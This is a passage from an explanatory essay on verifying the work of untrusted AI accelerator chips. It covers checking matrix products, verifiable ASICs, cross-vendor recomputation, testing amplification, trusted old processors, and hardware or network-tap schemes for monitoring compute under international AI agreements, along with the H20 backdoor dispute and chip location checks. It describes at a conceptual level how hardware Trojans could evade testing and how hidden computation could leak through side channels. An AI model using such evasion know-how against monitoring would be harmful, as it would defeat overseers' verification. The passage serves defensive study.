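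Neural networks also contain operations that aren't matrix products. Alpay and Başaran handle attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, by recomputing its one nonlinear step and checking the matrix products on either side. A Trojan could act in any non-matrix operation that the owner leaves unchecked. HAMLOCK, for example, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class, and it could do this after the last checked matrix product.

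### Making an untrusted chip prove its answers

Matrix products are unusually easy to check. For other computations, the untrusted chip can do extra work to prove that its answer is right. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a pair of custom-made chips (ASICs) designed for this purpose. An advanced foundry that the owner doesn't trust makes the fast chip, called the prover, and a trusted foundry with older technology makes the slow one, called the verifier.

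Their system, Zebra, treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The verifier can't recompute every layer, so it cross-examines the prover:

1. The prover returns the output.
2. The verifier combines the output values into one number, using random weights.
3. Through a series of random questions, the two chips reduce the claim about this number to a similar claim about the layer before.
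4. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier has and can check for itself.

A prover that has given a wrong output must keep giving false answers that fit together, without knowing the next question. The probability that it succeeds is less than

(log₂ Y + 5 · d · log₂ G) / p

where Y is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer and p the prime. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The limit holds however powerful the prover is and whatever its factory did to it, doping changes included.

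The owner could run the whole computation on the trusted old chip, so Zebra is worthwhile only if the verifier and prover together use fewer resources than that. Wahby and colleagues report that one multiplication takes about a thousand times as much energy in a 350 nm process as in a 45 nm one, which leaves room for the prover's extra work. They found that Zebra outperforms the trusted chip alone when the two technologies are more than a decade apart and the computation has tens of thousands of operations. For large number-theoretic transforms, a relative of the Fourier transform, it did two to three times better. Even then it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the untrusted chip and accepting the answer unchecked. These results come from synthesis, simulation and a model of resource use, not from manufactured chips.

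They also did not count the work of preparing the verifier's data. The verifier needs fresh data for every run, which someone has to compute beforehand on trusted hardware and deliver on hard drives. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls this "a preposterous assumption" and includes the preparation in its accounting. Its new system, Giraffe, breaks even once it runs about 30 copies of the same computation in parallel.

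Neural networks partly suit Giraffe because they apply the same calculation to many inputs. But both systems require exact arithmetic modulo a prime, and comparisons, such as a clamp in a multiply-accumulate unit, make the circuits much larger. For matrix products, Freivalds' check is simpler and requires no extra work from the accelerator.

Wahby and colleagues assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and treat side channels as a separate topic. Their proofs show only that an answer is correct, so a prover that broadcast its inputs by radio would still pass verification.

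### Recomputing on another maker's chip

An owner can also run the same work on two accelerators and compare the answers. If the chips are the same model, the comparison can be exact. Alpay and Başaran found that two identical Blackwell cards gave bit-identical results for every matrix product tested, so a single flipped bit on one card stood out. But cards of the same model may contain the same Trojan, and the comparison could then miss it.

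Chips from different makers are less likely to share a Trojan, but they round differently. Veit cites a study by Wen and others, who ran 87,840 test models on five makers' chips and compared the outputs with those of an NVIDIA H200. AMD's MI300X matched the H200 on 99.8% of the models, Intel's chip on 99.6%, Huawei's Ascend 910B on 94.9% and Apple's M4 Pro on 85.9%. Some of the mismatches came from faulty software rather than rounding. In about 1,700 cases, a program tried to read data outside its permitted range, and AMD's system returned a plausible number where NVIDIA's and Intel's reported an error.

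An owner who compared 10,000 results a day and saw a 0.2% disagreement rate would have 20 false alarms a day to investigate. *TAO* (2025) reduces the problem by accepting any answer within a tolerance set for each operation, and by tracing a dispute to the first operation where the two results diverge. This works across chips from different makers, but small deliberate errors can still pass, just as they can in Freivalds' check with rounding.

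*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the tolerance by emulating a GPU's rounding in software on an ordinary CPU. The emulator has to add numbers in the same order as the GPU did, so the GPU's owner must record the GPU model, the software versions, how the neural network was divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch. Researchers also have to know the GPU's arithmetic rules, and the work of Khattak and Mikaitis helps with this. The emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed, so for now it suits spot checks.

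Chips from different brands may not be independent. Wahby and colleagues reject the use of two foundries as a full defence because the foundries might collude. They counted only 13 top-end foundries worldwide, in five countries. TSMC makes the most advanced GPUs for both NVIDIA and AMD, and a handful of firms supply the memory for nearly all accelerators. Comparing an NVIDIA result with an AMD one therefore protects well against a Trojan in either company's design, but less well against one introduced in the parts or factories they share.

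### Testing amplification

A Trojan can evade testing by waiting for a special input or by counting runs until testing is likely to be over. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) proposed a defence against both.

A small trusted controller splits every input into random shares, as in masking, and sends them to separate chips that compute the answer together. Each chip receives only random-looking numbers, so an attacker can't trigger a Trojan with a special input, and the inputs don't reveal whether the chip is being tested or doing real work. A Trojan could still count runs and activate after a certain number, so the tester runs each group of chips a secret random number of times, from 1 to t, before putting it to use.

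Suppose a Trojan will misbehave on one particular run, and the owner uses the group n times after testing. The Trojan's chosen run falls within those n uses with probability at most

n/t

With 1,000 uses and up to 100,000 tests, the chance that a group fails is 1%. If three separately tested groups vote on each answer, two must fail together for the vote to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. The name refers to the way voting turns a modest assurance from testing into a strong one.

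The guarantee holds only for a limited number of runs, which depends on how much testing was done. To bring the risk down to 1% for an accelerator with a working life of five years, an owner might have to test it for up to 500 years. Using more groups reduces the testing needed, but even nine groups with a majority vote would need testing for up to ten times the working life to bring the risk down to roughly 0.1%. The scheme makes more sense for a chip that signs a few thousand important documents than for one that does trillions of multiplications a second.

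It also assumes that the chips can communicate only through the controller. If that holds, it helps with secrecy too, because one chip's share reveals nothing about the secret. A Trojan that sent its chip's share out by radio would violate this assumption, and if the same factory had put the Trojan in all the chips, the attacker could collect every share.

### A trusted part small enough to inspect

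All of these methods move trust from the accelerator to something smaller, such as a checker, a verifier or a controller. The smaller the trusted part is, the more practical it is to examine completely.

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a warhead, and the owner doesn't want to reveal its design. Both have to rely on a device that measures the object's radiation and shows only "yes" or "no". The owner fears that the device will record secrets, and the inspector fears that it will show "yes" for any object.

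Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, built a device for measuring warheads around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II. Nobody making a 6502 in the 1970s could have known that it would be used to measure warheads, so it is very unlikely to contain a Trojan designed to interfere with those measurements. The processor also has only a few thousand transistors, all large enough to see with an ordinary microscope.

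The argument depends on the chip really being old. A government could manufacture a modern copy and print a 1970s date on it, so the parties would have to choose chips at random from a large stock and inspect some of them. They would need to take the same care with the memory and the circuit that digitises the detector's signal.

A 6502 could hardly supervise an accelerator directly, because it has no multiplication instruction and takes roughly a hundred clock cycles to multiply two 8-bit numbers. At 1 MHz, one round of Freivalds' check for n = 8,192 would take more than five hours. But it could compare two 32-byte hashes in about a millisecond. An old or very simple chip is therefore best suited to the final decision, comparing results from faster machines and opening or closing a gate.

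A design between these extremes may be more useful. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points to TrustGuard, which places a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic, checks its memory accesses and holds back any output until the results match. TrustGuard's developers tested it in simulation and built an FPGA prototype with 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough to make formal verification realistic. The FPGA that runs the code would still need checking.

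### Could rival states trust the same chip?

The hardest case is an agreement between rival governments to limit how they develop or use AI. Each would want evidence about what the other's data centres were computing, and neither would trust the other's claims or chips.

Some proposals build the evidence-gathering into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) discusses accelerators that could report how much computing a training run used, how the chips were connected or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a more detailed design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator's data and apply rules that the parties had agreed on. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering or respond to it. The processor's design would be open to everyone,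 and the parties could update the rules.

This arrangement would let the accelerator's owner reveal very little. The guarantee processor would have access to the model and the data, but only a signed statement such as "this run stayed below the limit" would leave the enclosure. The processor could also stop a forbidden computation before it finished.

Cankaya's draft, which MIRI hosts, recommends that researchers "strongly" de-prioritise processors meant for two rival nations to trust. It proposes a system that watches from outside instead:

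1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of accelerators, and send the inspectors only hashes of it.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the original data and can't change it later without changing the hashes.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner enters the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room, trusted by the owner, the inspectors and a third party respectively, repeat the computations and check them against the agreed rules.
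5. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree on it.

Optical fibre makes the cross-checking possible. A splitter made of two fused glass fibres gives each side an identical copy of every message. The splitter contains no electronics, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If the inspectors' tap sent out more than hashes, the owner would see the extra data in its own copy. The owner's equipment then re-sends each message at a different time, which removes any information hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the content hasn't changed.

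Each side can use fast accelerators in the sealed room without trusting them. A small trusted device sends the accelerator the inputs but never the answer that the owner claimed, then compares the accelerator's output with that answer. A Trojan designed to cover up a false claim would have to output the same false answer without having received it.

#### Where the two plans disagree

The plans assume different answers to whether a small chip can be verified well enough for an enemy to rely on it. Cankaya cites altered doping and the record of arms control, where three decades of work produced only very simple mutually trusted electronics. These are strong reasons to doubt that accelerators can be verified, but weaker ones for a guarantee processor that designers could build in an old process, with an open layout and no look-alike cells. If the chip were as small as those that Puschner and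 colleagues imaged, even doping-sensitive microscopy might be practical for a sample. But the guarantee processor would have to keep up with an accelerator, which pushes its designers towards newer and larger circuits.

They also differ on whether an enclosure can resist tampering by its owner. A guarantee processor sits for years in a building that the suspected party controls, and a single key extracted from it could let that party forge its statements. Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to solve this soon, if ever, against a capable state, and would use cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment. The side-channel attacks on small accelerators support this caution, since they needed only physical access and time. But guards would protect an enclosure as well as a network tap, so the need for them doesn't favour either design. It does count against the claim that enclosures could replace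 on-site inspection.

Cankaya's plan depends on all relevant activity being visible in network traffic. A group of accelerators could run a forbidden computation and send the results out through a side channel, or hide them in permitted traffic. Even MIRI's proposed limit on side channels would allow a steady flow of text. Exact recomputation prevents data from being hidden in the rounding digits, provided that the emulator can handle every program the data centre runs. Cankaya lists as unsolved the question of how much covert AI work a small leak would permit. A processor next to the accelerator would be better placed to monitor work that never produces network traffic.

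The last disagreement is about time. New accelerators take years to design and manufacture, and millions of existing ones have no guarantee processor. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Network taps and optical splitters are ordinary commercial products, but nobody has built the sealed room, or the device that would strip hidden messages from the traffic in the tamper-resistant form Cankaya wants. The plan could probably be ready sooner than a new generation of chips, but engineers haven't demonstrated that it could be installed in weeks or months.

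Both plans would also produce false alarms. A hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or one of the silent errors that occur in large GPU clusters. If the parties treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but excusing them all would let a cheat blame the hardware. Cankaya proposes that the parties first measure the normal error rate and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

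Cankaya's plan seems better for rivals that need an agreement soon, because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Allies, or a company and its regulator, have less reason to fear a doping attack, and for them a guarantee processor could be cheaper and less intrusive than a sealed room full of duplicate computers.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle a suspicion about a chip. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The agency referred to American proposals for tracking exported chips and asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, but its announcement contained no technical evidence. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them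 remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer published a longer denial that also covered kill switches and spyware.

In principle, the agency had the easier task because one example that independent engineers could reproduce would be enough. It could be a sequence of network messages that made H20s from several sources shut down or report their location. Suspicious firmware would also be worth publishing, though the two sides might dispute its purpose.

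NVIDIA had to show that something doesn't exist. It could publish the firmware and the RTL of the management processor, and let Chinese engineers compare some chips with the layout. This would rule out much, including any remote-control function that NVIDIA's own designers had openly included. But it wouldn't rule out a few swapped cells or a change in doping, and it would give valuable designs to possible competitors.

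The accusation was narrower than a general claim that the chip contains a Trojan, though, so part of it can be tested without NVIDIA's help. A remote command has to reach the chip and a location report has to leave it, so the owner of a data centre can disconnect the chips from the internet, or record all of their traffic and look for messages that the workload doesn't explain. Months of clean records would be good evidence against routine tracking. They would be little help in ruling out a shutdown command that nobody had yet sent, and no help in ruling out a chip built to fail on a certain date.

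### What a required security function would add

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have legally required some of the functions that worried Beijing. The original version called for advanced AI chips to be equipped with a way to verify their location before they were exported, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that showed signs of tampering.

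A chip can prove roughly where it is without a satellite receiver. A server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

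This works only if the key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer near the server and send the accelerator anywhere. A smuggler could try to recover the key by measuring the chip's power consumption, so the designers would have to protect the signing circuit with masking or a similar defense.

The requirement would mean that a buyer also has to verify a key, firmware and a route to the network. It would also make tampering easier to hide. Messages that would have no explanation on today's chips might pass as location checks, and a Trojan in the signing circuit would already have a way to communicate.

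The manufacturer could reduce this problem by keeping the location circuit separate and publishing its design. A noninterference proof could then show that nothing in the accelerator's memory or arithmetic affects the replies, and a second proof could show that the location circuit can't influence the chip's calculations. The second proof would be impossible for a function that disables a smuggled chip, because that function is meant to influence what the chip does. Even with both proofs, the buyer would need evidence that the manufactured chip matched the published design.
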